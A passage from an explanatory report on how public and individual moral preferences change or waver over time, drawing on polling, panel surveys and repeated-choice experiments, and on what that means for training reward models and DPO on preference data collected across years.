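The last column assumes that the mix of ages stays the same. The explanations give identical results for the past, but if events stopped changing opinion tomorrow, support would keep rising at the full rate under one explanation and stop rising under another. Following the same individuals for years wouldn't show which explanation is correct either, because everyone gets a year older each calendar year.

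An assumption from outside the data can narrow the range. If we are confident that ageing doesn't make people more supportive (a is zero or less), then p must be at least 1 and c at most 0.5, which rules out the second explanation. Fosse and Winship recommend stating such assumptions openly and working out the bounds they imply. Some popular methods rely on unstated assumptions. For example, Luo showed that the Intrinsic Estimator, which is reputed to need few assumptions, imposes a hidden constraint on the three slopes.

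The problem affects only the straight-line trends. Surveys can detect a bend, such as a sudden drop in a single year among people of all ages, without any of these assumptions.

### A fast change and its partial reversal

Few opinions have moved as far in a few decades as American support for same-sex marriage. The polling company Gallup (2026) has asked since 1996 whether the law should recognise such marriages as valid, with the same rights as traditional ones. These are its readings, using the first poll in the main series for years with more than one:

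| Years | Percentage who say such marriages should be valid |
|---|---|
| 1996, 1999 | 27, 35 |
| 2004 to 2009 | 42, 37, 42, 46, 40, 40 |
| 2010 to 2014 | 44, 53, 50, 53, 55 |
| 2015 to 2019 | 60, 61, 64, 67, 63 |
| 2020 to 2024 | 67, 70, 71, 71, 69 |
| 2025, 2026 | 68, 65 |

Cohort replacement, in which younger generations take the place of older ones, can explain only part of the rise in support for same-sex marriage. In 2026, 78% of adults under 35 supported it, compared with 52% of those aged 55 or over, a gap of 26 points. If newcomers had always been about that much more supportive than the people they replaced, replacing half the adult population would have added only 13 points. Support rose by 44 points between 1996 and 2022, so many people must have changed their minds.

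The recent decline is probably real, but it is less certain than the rise, and its size is unclear. The 2026 poll has a margin of error of 4 points. If the earlier polls had a similar one, the margin for a difference between two polls is nearly 6 points, about the size of the drop since 2023. But each of the last three readings was lower than the one before, and the share of Americans who call gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable has also fallen, from 71% in 2022 to 62% in 2026, after rising from 40% in 2001.

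Cohort replacement can't explain a decline in support for same-sex marriage, because young people are still more supportive than older people. According to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), most of the change occurred among Republicans, whose support fell from 55% in 2022 to 37% in 2026. Support among independents fell by six points to 67%, and among Democrats it stayed at 87%. Part of the Republican drop could be due to supporters of same-sex marriage leaving the party. But switching parties can't lower the national figure, so some people have probably turned against same-sex marriage. The gap between Republicans and Democrats was already the largest Gallup had recorded in 2025, at 47 points, and grew to 50 points in 2026.

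A target based on the average would have fallen by six points since 2022. If a developer had instead kept a separate target for each party, one target would have fallen by 18 points and another would not have changed.

### Whether adults change their minds for good

Gallup interviews different people each year, so it can't follow anyone's views over time. Panel studies do this by questioning the same people repeatedly. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) used three panels from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. The survey interviewed each panel three times over four years, and together the panels covered 2006 to 2014.

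Two models give different accounts of how a person arrives at an answer to a survey question. In the active updating model, people adjust their previous answer, and the change lasts until something else moves them. In the settled dispositions model, each person has a fixed baseline, usually formed before adulthood, and departs from it only temporarily.

The two accounts differ in what best predicts the third answer. If people update, the second answer is the best guide, because it already contains everything that happened before. If people are settled, the first and second answers are equally good guides, since both are noisy readings of the same baseline. Kiley and Vaisey therefore fitted this equation to 183 survey items:

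predicted third answer = k + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here k is a constant and β measures how predictable people's answers are overall. A φ of 0.5 means the first two answers count equally, which is consistent with settled views. A φ near 1 suggests lasting change.

Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of updating for 75 of the items, about 40%. Most of the others had a φ only slightly above 0.5. One item asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion if she became pregnant from rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered all three times, 257 gave a different answer the second time. If these changes were all temporary, about half of the 257, or 129, should have repeated their new answer the third time. Instead, 147 did, and Kiley and Vaisey took the surplus of 18 people as the evidence of lasting change. That is probably too low, because the 129 would also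 include some people who had changed their minds permanently. If all such people kept their new answer and half of the others did, about 37 people changed their minds permanently, less than 2% of the sample.

For most items, they estimated that fewer than 1% of people changed lastingly, and the estimate was never above 5%. Where younger and older people differed, the young usually updated more. Lasting change in political ideology and in trust of other people disappeared after age 30. On a few items, such as whether ageing parents should live with their children, older people updated more, perhaps because the young had never had to think about the question.

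All six items about gay rights showed updating, which is evidence that many Americans changed their minds about same-sex marriage. Kiley and Vaisey link this to the attention the issue received and to the decision of leading politicians, including Barack Obama, to support it. Support for legalising marijuana also rose in those years, but they attribute that mainly to cohort replacement. Two similar-looking trends can therefore combine the two parts of the formula above in different proportions.

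*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) reanalysed the same data, treating each item in each panel as a separate case and comparing how well the two accounts fitted all three answers. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of the 536 cases and active updating in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Updating fitted better in every panel for only three items, all about behaviour: reading a newspaper, going to bars and having a gun in the home. It also fitted better for the marijuana item in at least one panel, so the contrast between that item and same-sex marriage may be less sharp than it first appeared.

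Four years may be too short to catch slow change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) used longer panels, some lasting decades, and a model in which each person's answers could rise or fall along their own line. This model fitted best for 297 of 428 items, according to *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* (Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues). But people's answers shifted by only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years on average (the standard deviation measures how widely answers are spread).

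Edelmann and colleagues think the two sides disagree less than they appear to, because both found small but lasting change on most items. In their view, both sides had focused on whether people change, when it is more useful to ask how much. To measure this, they used 609 items from seven panels in Australia, Germany, Great Britain, Switzerland and the United States. They set aside temporary fluctuation and divided the remaining variation in people's answers into stable differences between people and lasting change within them. Lasting change made up 9.4% of this variation for the median item and 26% for the item with the largest share.

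That measure can make a change in the average look smaller than it is. Suppose that people's views have a standard deviation of 1 point, and that everyone moves up steadily by 1 point during the panel. The average moves by a full standard deviation, but lasting change makes up only 1/13 of the variation, or about 8%, because steady movement over a range of 1 point has a variance of 1/12, compared with 1 for the differences between people. Kiley and Vaisey's φ misses shared shifts entirely, because the constant k absorbs them. Using their second method, which allows for shared shifts, Vaisey and Kiley found that most items were compatible with no change in the average over four years. So large shared shifts were probably rare in those panels, though they could still occur on a few prominent issues.

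This evidence affects whom a developer should ask when updating a target. On a topic where adults have settled views, asking the same raters again every few years would mostly produce their old answers plus noise, and would miss the change that comes from new people reaching adulthood. On a topic in the news, the same raters might have changed their views. However, the panels asked about politics, religion and family life, and people's views on how a chatbot should behave are probably less settled than their views on abortion.

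### Countries moving apart

The World Values Survey has polled national samples since 1981, and 76 countries have taken part at least twice. Forty of its questions about values appeared in all seven waves up to 2022, and the countries' average answers moved further apart on 27 of them.

The gaps grew most on questions about tolerance and individual freedom, such as whether homosexuality, euthanasia or divorce is justifiable and whether children should learn obedience. Support for individual freedom on these questions rose in Europe, Oceania and the Americas but stayed roughly stable in Asia and Africa. On a scale from 0 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable), Australians' average rating of divorce rose from 0.45 to 0.74 between their first and last surveys, while Pakistanis' average rose only from 0.10 to 0.15. The share of people who called obedience an important quality in a child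 fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

Countries can also diverge while moving in the same direction. Between 2000 and 2020, the average rating of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Both populations became more accepting, but the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30.

Some of the measured divergence could come from a change in which countries were surveyed, because far fewer took part in the first wave than in later ones. But among the 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, values were also further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, so the countries that joined later don't account for all of the divergence. Among these 33 countries, the divergence did not grow significantly after the 2000s. Neighbouring countries, meanwhile, became more alike.

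This matters for any developer who uses one set of preferences to serve many countries. A pooled average that suited two populations about equally well in the 1980s may now be far from both. Updating the preferences to match a change in one country could also make them fit another country worse. For example, if the developer noticed that Australians care less about obedience than they used to and made the same adjustment everywhere, the result would be further from what Pakistanis say they want.

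### Whether the direction is predictable

If values moved in a known direction, a developer could predict future values instead of collecting new data. There is some evidence that they do. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports a broad shift towards permissiveness in rules about everyday behaviour, based on a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. Some views have also nearly disappeared. Kiley and Vaisey note that over 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage in 1972, but three decades later the view was so rare that the General Social Survey dropped the question.

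An influential theory by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart gives a reason to expect such a trend. He argued that as countries become richer and safer, people care less about group obedience and more about self-expression. The World Values Survey supports this only in part. Richer countries do tend to have similar values, but in Asia and Africa growing wealth has mostly not come with the shift seen in the West. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person doubled from about $25,000 to $50,000 in both Canada and Hong Kong. In roughly the same period, the share of people who wanted children to learn responsibility rose from 19% to 52% in Hong Kong but fell from 53% to 47% in Canada.

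Forecasts can fail within a single country too. Between 1996 and 2022, American support for same-sex marriage grew by about 1.7 points a year. Extending that trend from 2022 would have predicted 78% for 2026, which is 13 points too high. Acceptance of changing one's gender fell from 46% in 2021 to 38% in 2026, though a forecaster might have expected it to follow the same path. Cohort replacement by itself should have raised the average, since 57% of adults under 35 accept it, compared with 24% of those aged 55 or over.

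Change that comes from younger cohorts replacing older ones is easier to forecast, because most of the adults of 2040 are already adults today. If their views stay settled, a developer can estimate how support will change as the older ones die, although the views of today's children remain a guess. The forecast fails when people within cohorts change their views, which seems most likely on prominent political issues, where a wrong target would also attract the most objections. A developer could reasonably project a slow drift for a few years on topics that get little public attention, but would need fresh data on contested ones. A forecast can't establish whether a trend is moral progress.

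### Whether a question keeps its meaning

All these comparisons assume that a question asked decades apart refers to the same thing each time, which is sometimes false. In Kiley and Vaisey's analysis, the item with the strongest evidence of updating was confidence in the people running the executive branch of the US government. The change was clear only in the panel during which Obama replaced George W. Bush, where φ was 0.95, compared with 0.57 in the panel that fell entirely within Obama's presidency. People could have kept the same standards for a president and still changed their answer, because the question now referred to someone else.

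Questions about public spending have a similar weakness. Respondents say whether the government spends too much, too little or the right amount on something. Someone who thinks $100 million is the right amount will answer "too little" when the budget is $90 million and "too much" when it is $110 million.

The same-sex marriage question has also changed in this way. In 1996, saying that such marriages should be valid meant supporting a change in the law. Since the Supreme Court legalised them nationwide in 2015, the same answer has meant keeping the law as it is. Some people may support whatever the current law is, which could account for part of the measured change.

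Poll results also depend on a question's wording and the questions around it. Gallup first asked about marriages "between homosexuals" and later about marriages "between same-sex couples". In 2006 it tried each wording on half of its sample. Support was 39% with the old wording and 42% with the new, a difference that chance could explain. The order of questions seems to have mattered more. Support was 33% in March 2004, 42% in May and 32% in July, but opinion probably didn't rise and fall that much in four months. In the May poll, questions about gay rights and relations came before the one about marriage, and in the other two they did not. An effect of that size can't account for a rise of 44 points, but it is larger than the whole decline since 2022.

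Preference data for AI systems would face the same problem if developers collected it for decades. A rater who calls a reply "helpful" probably means that it is helpful compared with typical chatbot replies. As chatbots improve, the same reply would get lower ratings even from people whose values hadn't changed. A developer could check for this by including some old replies in each new round of comparisons. If raters had only come to expect more, they should rate all the old replies lower but still rank them in the same order. If the order changed, their preferences might have changed as well.

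## How one person's moral judgments shift, and how to tell change from noise

A rater who prefers one answer in March and another in June may have changed their mind, been torn both times, or misread the question once. Developers usually ask each person each question only once, so they can't tell which of these happened. Some researchers have asked the same people the same moral questions several times within days or weeks. Few people's values should change much in that time, so the results give a rough idea of how much of the change in preference data is noise.

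### Choosing who gets a kidney

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including their number of children, their years on the waiting list, the years of life they would gain, how much they used to drink and whether they had committed violent crimes. A session contained 60 choices and took about 22 minutes. People could do up to five sessions, on average about two days apart. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and 132 completed all five.

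Six of the choices appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and the side on which each patient appeared, to make the repeats harder to recognise. In two of the six choices, seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In another two, two facts favoured each patient and the patients were equal on the other four. In the hardest two, four facts favoured each patient.

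The researchers defined response stability as the share of showings in which a person gave their most common answer. Someone who picks the same patient in five of six showings scores 83%. Depending on the scenario, people departed from their most common answer 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when different facts favored different patients.

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) had found something similar with fewer people and more repetition. It analysed 19 people in one study and 52 in another, over up to ten sessions in two weeks. Individuals gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on pairs where nearly everyone chose the same patient, but departed from it 10–15% of the time on pairs that divided people. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger study never contradicted themselves on a repeated pair.

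Carelessness doesn't seem to explain much of this. In the larger study, people had to confirm each choice in a window, and on the repeated pairs they went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over their unusual answers, averaging 13.7 seconds on one contested pair, compared with 9.1 seconds for their usual ones. People clicking at random to finish sooner would probably have been faster.

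### How often noise alone produces a contradiction

Suppose that a person has a settled preference but departs from it with probability p each time, independently of what they said before. If we ask them twice, their answers contradict each other when exactly one of the two is a departure:

P(contradiction) = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

With p = 10%, this comes to 18%. So a developer who repeats a survey and finds that 18% of answers have reversed has no evidence yet that anyone's values have changed.

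| Chance of a departure (p) | Contradictions between two answers | Average departures from the usual answer over six showings |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 5% |
| 10% | 18% | 10% |
| 20% | 32% | 19% |
| 50% (tossing a coin) | 50% | 34% |

In the kidney experiment, people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, so we should compare that rate with p, not 2p(1 − p). If all these departures were noise of this simple kind, people asked the same question twice would contradict themselves about 11–32% of the time.

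The last row shows how a stability score can overstate a person's consistency. Someone who answers a question six times by tossing a coin will usually give one answer more often than the other, which then counts as their usual answer. They would look about 66% stable despite having no preference. An average of 20% departures could therefore mean that everyone wavers a fifth of the time, or that nearly 60% of people answer at random while everyone else never wavers. On the contested pairs in Boerstler and colleagues' larger study, individual scores ranged from 50% to 100%, so people clearly differed in how much they wavered.

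Keswani and colleagues argue that the departures aren't just random noise, because people made more of them when they found the choice hard. But we should expect the same pattern from someone with fixed values, because under the Bradley–Terry formula, close scores produce more contradictions than distant ones even if the scores never change.

Part of the link with difficulty may also come from how they measured it. They fitted a model to each person's other choices and called a repeated choice difficult if the model gave the two patients similar scores. When someone answers inconsistently, such a model gives every fact less weight, so all of that person's choices look difficult. Boerstler and colleagues avoided this by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size. They still found that people were less stable when the scores were closer, with a correlation of 0.43 between stability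 and the gap in scores, so the link is probably real.

Noise can distort an alignment target even when nobody's values change. Averaging over many people cancels it out only if both sides are equally noisy. Suppose 55% of people prefer patient A but find the choice hard, and answer B 20% of the time. The other 45% prefer B, are more certain, and answer A only 5% of the time. A then gets 0.55 × 0.80 + 0.45 × 0.05, or about 46% of the answers, and loses even though most people prefer A. One of the contested pairs in Boerstler and colleagues' study split 52.9% to 47.1%, so a much smaller difference in noise could decide the winner.

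### Whether people changed how they weigh the facts

Six repeated choices are a small part of what each person answered. To use the rest, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, which estimated how much weight the person gave to each fact. They then had the models from two sessions predict the same 10,000 random choices and measured how often the predictions matched, with a correction for chance:

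model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two models agree on 80% of choices and chance alone would give 50%, the score is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

The score was lower for sessions that were further apart, as we would expect if people's values were drifting. But the link was weak, with a Spearman correlation (a correlation of ranks, from −1 to 1) of −0.12, so the time gap accounts for between 1% and 2% of the variation in ranks. Unfamiliarity with the task could also explain the link. Each person's widest gap is between their first and last sessions, so if people answered oddly in the first session while getting used to the task, agreement would be lower across wider gaps even if their values never changed.

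For their version of this measure, Boerstler and colleagues compared real people with an invented decision-maker that follows a fixed rule. In one study, it gives the kidney to whoever has waited longer, breaks ties by the number of elderly dependents, and then applies further tie-breakers. Models fitted to separate sessions of its answers agreed on only about 88% of choices, because 60 answers aren't enough to recover the rule exactly. Models fitted to separate sessions of the same real person agreed on about 80%, and models of two different people agreed on about 74%. People therefore resembled themselves across sessions only slightly more than they resembled other people.

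The researchers took the gap between 80% and 88% as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. However, their invented decision-maker never departs from its rule, whereas real people departed from their usual answers 10–15% of the time on contested pairs. Noisy answers make the fitted models differ more, even if the person's values stay the same. A fairer comparison would use an invented decision-maker that departs from its rule as often as the real participants departed from their usual answers. This noise might explain some or all of the gap.

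### Four types of participant

Keswani and colleagues divided their 404 participants by whether they were above or below the median on each kind of stability.

| Repeated answers | Weights from session to session | People | What they tended to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few facts at the start and on fewer later |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Relied on more facts at the start and on fewer later |
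| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Relied on many facts throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Relied on the most facts and kept changing their weights |

These labels are relative, because splitting a group at the median puts about half of it in the "unstable" category however consistent everyone is. The two kinds of stability were also strongly correlated (0.65), so most people fell into the first or last group. This correlation is unsurprising, since noisy answers lower both scores.

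The researchers describe the last group as significantly changing how much importance they gave to different facts. They measured this by adding up the squared changes in each person's weights from one session to the next. This total correlated strongly with session number (0.74), but it can only grow, so some correlation would appear in anyone whose fitted weights moved at all. This group also spent less time on each choice than the people who were unstable only in their repeated answers. Some of the 153 may have been changing their values, but many were probably just less careful or less sure.

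### Patterns that would reveal real change

Researchers can separate noise from change by repeating a question within a session. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012) explain the reasoning in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, a study of choices about risk. They assume that a person's true preferences can change between blocks of questions but not within one, so they treat any contradiction within a block as error.

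Let w be the rate of contradictions within a session and b the rate between two sessions. If a person's true preference has switched between the sessions with probability s, then:

b = (1 − s)w + s(1 − w) = w + s(1 − 2w)

The term 1 − w appears because someone whose preference has switched will contradict their earlier answer unless exactly one of the two answers is an error. Solving for the amount of real change gives s = (b − w) / (1 − 2w). If people contradict themselves 18% of the time within a session (w) and 25% between sessions (b), about 11% have a different preference in the later session.

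A difference between sessions may still be temporary. Someone might be more forgiving of criminals on days when they are in a good mood. The table gives the contradiction rates for three made-up people, all with p = 10%.

| What happens to the preference | Same session | Next session | Two sessions later | Four sessions later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| A mood reverses it in 6% of sessions | 18% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
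| It has a 3% chance of switching for good after each session | 18% | 20% | 22% | 25% |

With noise alone, the rate stays flat. Moods raise it as soon as a new session begins, after which it stays flat. Only lasting change makes it keep rising as the gap between sessions grows. A developer who asked once in the first session and once in the fifth would get 25% with either moods or lasting change, and couldn't tell which was the cause. Without repeating questions within a session, the developer couldn't rule out a higher level of noise either.

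The kidney experiment suited this test because it showed the repeated choices twice per session. But the response stability score pools all the showings, whether minutes or days apart, so the 6–20% figure could reflect any mix of noise, moods and lasting change.

A third answer from the same person can also help tell change from noise, as it did in Kiley and Vaisey's analysis of panel surveys. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, applied a similar test to dilemmas in which someone must die so that five others can live. They asked 288 people about six dilemmas twice, 6–8 days apart, and asked 241 of them again a week later. Between the first two rounds, an average of 14% of people changed sides on each dilemma, with a range of 8–20% across the six.

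Most of these changes didn't last. People who had changed sides once had about five times the odds of changing again in the third round. Simple noise would produce a difference in that direction. If people have fixed views and enough noise to produce 14% reversals, half of those who reversed once will reverse again, compared with about 8% of the others. If the first reversals had been lasting changes of mind, the people who made them should have stayed where they were, and some may have.

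### Reasons, fatigue and learning

Keswani and colleagues want AI systems to follow legitimate changes in people's moral views, such as those that come from reflection, and to ignore arbitrary ones, such as those that come from tiredness. A developer would need a way to measure the difference. How long a change lasts isn't enough to go on, because a person can form a lasting habit of ignoring relevant facts, or change their mind for a good reason and change it back a few days later for a better one.

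Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked people whether thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind about any. About 16% said it had for at least one, but these people accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. Questionnaires on open-mindedness and reflection barely predicted who would change sides. This suggests that most reversals didn't come from reasons. But people often misjudge why they changed, and some who reported a change of mind had given the same ratings throughout. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest a better test, in which people read arguments against their own judgments between rounds. If a random half of the participants got the arguments, any extra lasting change in that half would be a response to reasons.

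So far we have assumed that each person has a preference and reports it with some error. Some psychologists think that people often construct their preferences while deciding, instead of recalling existing ones. This is plausible for decisions about who should get a kidney. Few people have worked out how many years on a waiting list should count for as much as having a child to support, so they have to decide while taking the survey. If so, some early contradictions occur because the person hasn't formed a settled preference yet, not because they misreported one.

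The two groups with stable answers came to rely on fewer facts over the sessions. Someone might start by considering all eight facts and end up looking mostly at the years of life each patient would gain. Two different causes would produce these same choices. The person may have got tired of the task and checked only the fact they cared about most, in which case the earlier answers represent them better, because they were still considering everything. Or they may have tried out several considerations and learned which one mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better.

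The sessions were about two days apart, so ordinary tiredness should have worn off between them, though boredom might not have. Keswani and colleagues also asked people who completed all five sessions to score how much each fact had influenced them. The stable groups' scores matched their choices less well than other people's did, apparently because the stable groups named more facts as important than they had used. That fits fatigue slightly better than learning, since someone who had learned that a fact didn't matter should have said so. But the difference was barely significant, and it disappeared when people ranked the facts instead of scoring them. People may also name a fact because they feel they ought to care about it.

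Researchers could test for fatigue by varying the length of the sessions and checking whether people rely on fewer facts towards the end of each one and return to using more at the start of the next. They could also show people a choice in which their simple rule ignores a large difference between the patients, and ask whether they stand by the rule. These tests would show a developer what had changed, but not whether the person's earlier or later preferences should take priority.

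### What unstable answers do to a trained model

Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network for each person on 80% of that person's choices and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the group that was unstable on both measures than for the group that was stable on both. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on half of everyone's choices pooled together. The pooled model made more errors than the individual ones in every group, but the difference between the same two groups was only 5 points, mainly because the pooled model was less accurate for the stable group.

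Noisy answers are harder to predict by definition. If someone departs from a fixed preference 20% of the time, even a perfect model of that preference will mispredict 20% of their answers. The researchers also sorted people into groups partly by how often they departed from their usual answers, so a large gap in error between the groups was almost guaranteed. That gap doesn't show that the model got anyone's preferences wrong. When the model predicts a person's usual answer and they give a different one, the prediction may be closer to what they normally think.

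Error that grows over time is better evidence of change, because constant noise would keep it flat. The researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on the later ones. For the least stable group, error rose with the number of later questions in three of four tests, and the fourth narrowly missed significance. When the model was trained on the first session, the regression implies a modest rise for this group of roughly 4 percentage points between the 10th and the 240th later question, and about 2 points for the most stable group (if the regression uses the natural logarithm). Some people's weights may therefore have drifted within about a week, though people who became more careless during the study would also have become harder to predict.

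The remedy depends on the cause. Giving recent answers more weight can help with drift but makes noise worse, because the model then relies on fewer answers. Noise can be reduced by asking the same question several times. If a person departs from their preference 10% of the time, the majority of three independent answers is wrong only 2.8% of the time. At 20% noise, the figure is 10.4%. This requires three times as many answers, so it makes most sense for questions that are both important and close. It doesn't help when someone is indifferent, because the majority of three random answers is also random. Boerstler and colleagues point out that an indifferent person can have a consistent view and still give different answers. But the patients aren't indifferent to who gets the kidney, so a system would need to recognise such cases instead of treating the last answer as a preference.

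### From kidneys to chatbots

These studies followed people for days or weeks, and the five kidney sessions took about eight days on average. Few people have a child, lose a parent or fall seriously ill in so short a time. *Change in personal culture over the life course* cites growing evidence from long-running panels that people's values change after major life transitions. The kidney studies can therefore help us estimate how much noise to expect in moral judgments, but they are very little help in predicting how far a person's values will move in ten years.

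The participants were also lay people making hypothetical choices. Doctors' judgments may be more stable because they have made such decisions before, or less stable because they notice more complications. Fewer than a third of those who started the larger kidney study completed the required three valid sessions. Those who did were probably more conscientious than the average rater, so ordinary preference data may be noisier.

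Evidence about chatbots is limited. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which 10 people compared pairs of assistant answers and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of cases. The figure was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". If simple noise caused all the changes in the other 32%, p would be 20%, at the top of the range for kidneys. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, and some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other answer. Still, people are probably not much surer about the tone of a chatbot's reply than about who should get a kidney.

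The researchers responded by testing their models only on the "much better" comparisons. This gives a cleaner test, but a developer who filtered training data the same way would lose the difficult cases. Boerstler and colleagues note that, in moral choices, these cases reveal the most about where a person draws the line. A reward model trained only on clear preferences might learn that people dislike rude answers and wrong answers, but not how much bluntness they would accept in exchange for accuracy.

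## What happens to a system trained on past preferences

A model trained on comparisons collected over several years learns a blend of those years' preferences, which may not match the preferences of any one year. Adding new comparisons to the old ones every year may therefore fail to keep an assistant up to date.

### How old preferences turn into noise

Suppose a developer collects equal numbers of comparisons between three answers in two periods, and people's rankings reverse in between.

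| Data | 60% of people | 40% of people | Borda score of A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier period | A, B, C | B, A, C | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Later period | C, B, A | B, C, A | 0 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Both combined | – | – | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

Since a reward model ranks answers by Borda count, it would favour A if the developer trained it on only the earlier data and C if they used only the later data. Trained on both, it favours B by a wide margin, although a majority in each period preferred some other answer to B. Only the later population will use the assistant, and 60% of them would rather have C, so B is a less fair compromise than it may seem.

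Because the reward model has no input for the date, training treats disagreement between years as noise. Take a pair on which preferences have reversed. People now choose answer a with probability q, and they used to choose it with probability 1 − q. If a share m of the comparisons is old, then:

P(a chosen in the combined data) = (1 − m)q + m(1 − q)

We would get the same result if nobody had changed their mind and someone had swapped a random share m of the labels. With q = 90%, the fit changes like this:

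| Share of old data (m) | How often a wins in the data | Fitted lead of a |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 26% | −1.05 |

A small share of outdated labels only makes the model less confident. Once they make up more than half of the labels on a question, the model prefers the wrong answer. Ordinary labelling errors are less dangerous because they rarely reach half and collecting more data averages them out, whereas collecting more old data makes this problem worse. Outdated labels also cluster on topics where opinion has changed, so a model trained on a dataset that is 95% up to date could still give the old answer on the one question where opinion has reversed.

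### Training on comparisons directly

Some developers train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues introduced this method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), in 2023.

For any set of scores, there is a formula for the language model that best balances high scores against RLHF's penalty for moving away from the starting point:

π(a|x) is proportional to π_ref(a|x) × e^(r(x, a)/τ)

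Here π(a|x) is the probability that the trained model gives answer a to prompt x, π_ref(a|x) is the starting model's probability, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. We can also read the formula backwards and work out the score from the change in probability:

r(x, a) = τ log(π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)) + a term that is the same for every answer to x

The last term cancels when we subtract one answer's score from another's, and the Bradley–Terry formula only uses such differences. DPO therefore puts these implied scores into the usual loss, −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), and adjusts the language model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For example, suppose τ is 1 and training doubles the probability of one answer and halves that of another. The first answer's implied score is then higher by log 4, or about 1.39, which means a predicted 80% chance that people prefer it.

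Dropping the reward model doesn't help with old data, because DPO has no input for the date either.

### Giving recent comparisons more weight

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, propose a version of DPO for preferences that change. They start from a Bradley–Terry model in which the scores depend on the time t:

P(a preferred to b at time t) = σ(r(x, a, t) − r(x, b, t))

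Fitting separate scores for every period would leave little data for each. The researchers only want the scores for the present, T, so they keep all the comparisons and multiply each one's contribution to the loss by a weight:

weight = γ^(T − t − 1), with γ between 0 and 1

The newest comparisons, from time T − 1, have a weight of 1. If γ is 0.95, a comparison from 10 steps before T has a weight of 0.63, and one from 50 steps before T has a weight of about 0.08. As γ approaches 1, the method, called non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), approaches ordinary DPO.

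Choosing γ involves a tradeoff between relying on stale data and using too little data. The table assumes 100 time steps, with the same number of comparisons in each, and preferences that changed 20 steps ago. The last column shows how many equally weighted steps would give an equally precise average.

| γ | Share of the weight on outdated data | Equivalent number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | 80% | 100 |
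| 0.99 | 71% | 92 |
| 0.95 | 35% | 39 |
| 0.9 | 12% | 19 |
| 0.5 | almost 0% | 3 |

With γ at 0.95, outdated comparisons no longer outweigh current ones, so the model ranks a reversed pair correctly, but it estimates support for the new favourite at 62% when the true figure is 90%. With γ at 0.5, the old data have little effect, but the model has only about three steps' worth of data left and will fit a lot of noise.

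Son and colleagues divide the error in the same way, into a learning part that comes from limited data and a tracking part that comes from changing preferences. They recommend γ = 1 − √(B / (dT)), where B is an upper limit on the total change in preferences and d is the number of features that determine the scores. The more preferences have moved, the smaller γ should be. They prove that the expected loss from using the fitted model instead of the best one shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons, compared with n^(−1/2) for standard methods when preferences are fixed. Halving the guaranteed error therefore takes 16 times as much data instead of 4 times.

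The proof applies to simple models whose scores are weighted sums of features, and it requires knowing B, which developers would rarely know. It is also little use if preferences keep changing at a steady rate, because B then grows in proportion to n. The bound on the error is proportional to √B × n^(−1/4), so it gets larger as data accumulate.

### Tests on simulated drift

Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, using simulated changes in preferences. In one experiment, they took 10,000 pairs of answers from an existing dataset and spread them at random over 100 time steps. One reward model labeled the pairs before a certain step, and a different one labeled the later pairs. When the switch came late and the two reward models disagreed on nearly every pair, ordinary DPO learned the old preferences. NS-DPO's accuracy on the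 newest labels was up to 20 percentage points higher.

However, NS-DPO did no better than ordinary DPO when the two reward models disagreed on 70% of the pairs or fewer. A reversal of 70% of all preferences is far larger than any change in the opinion surveys. Even support for same-sex marriage, a single topic, moved by 44 points over 26 years. In another experiment, on comparisons from Bai and colleagues' harmlessness data, NS-DPO did better than ordinary DPO even at 70%, but the researchers had calculated γ from the date of the switch, which a developer wouldn't normally know.

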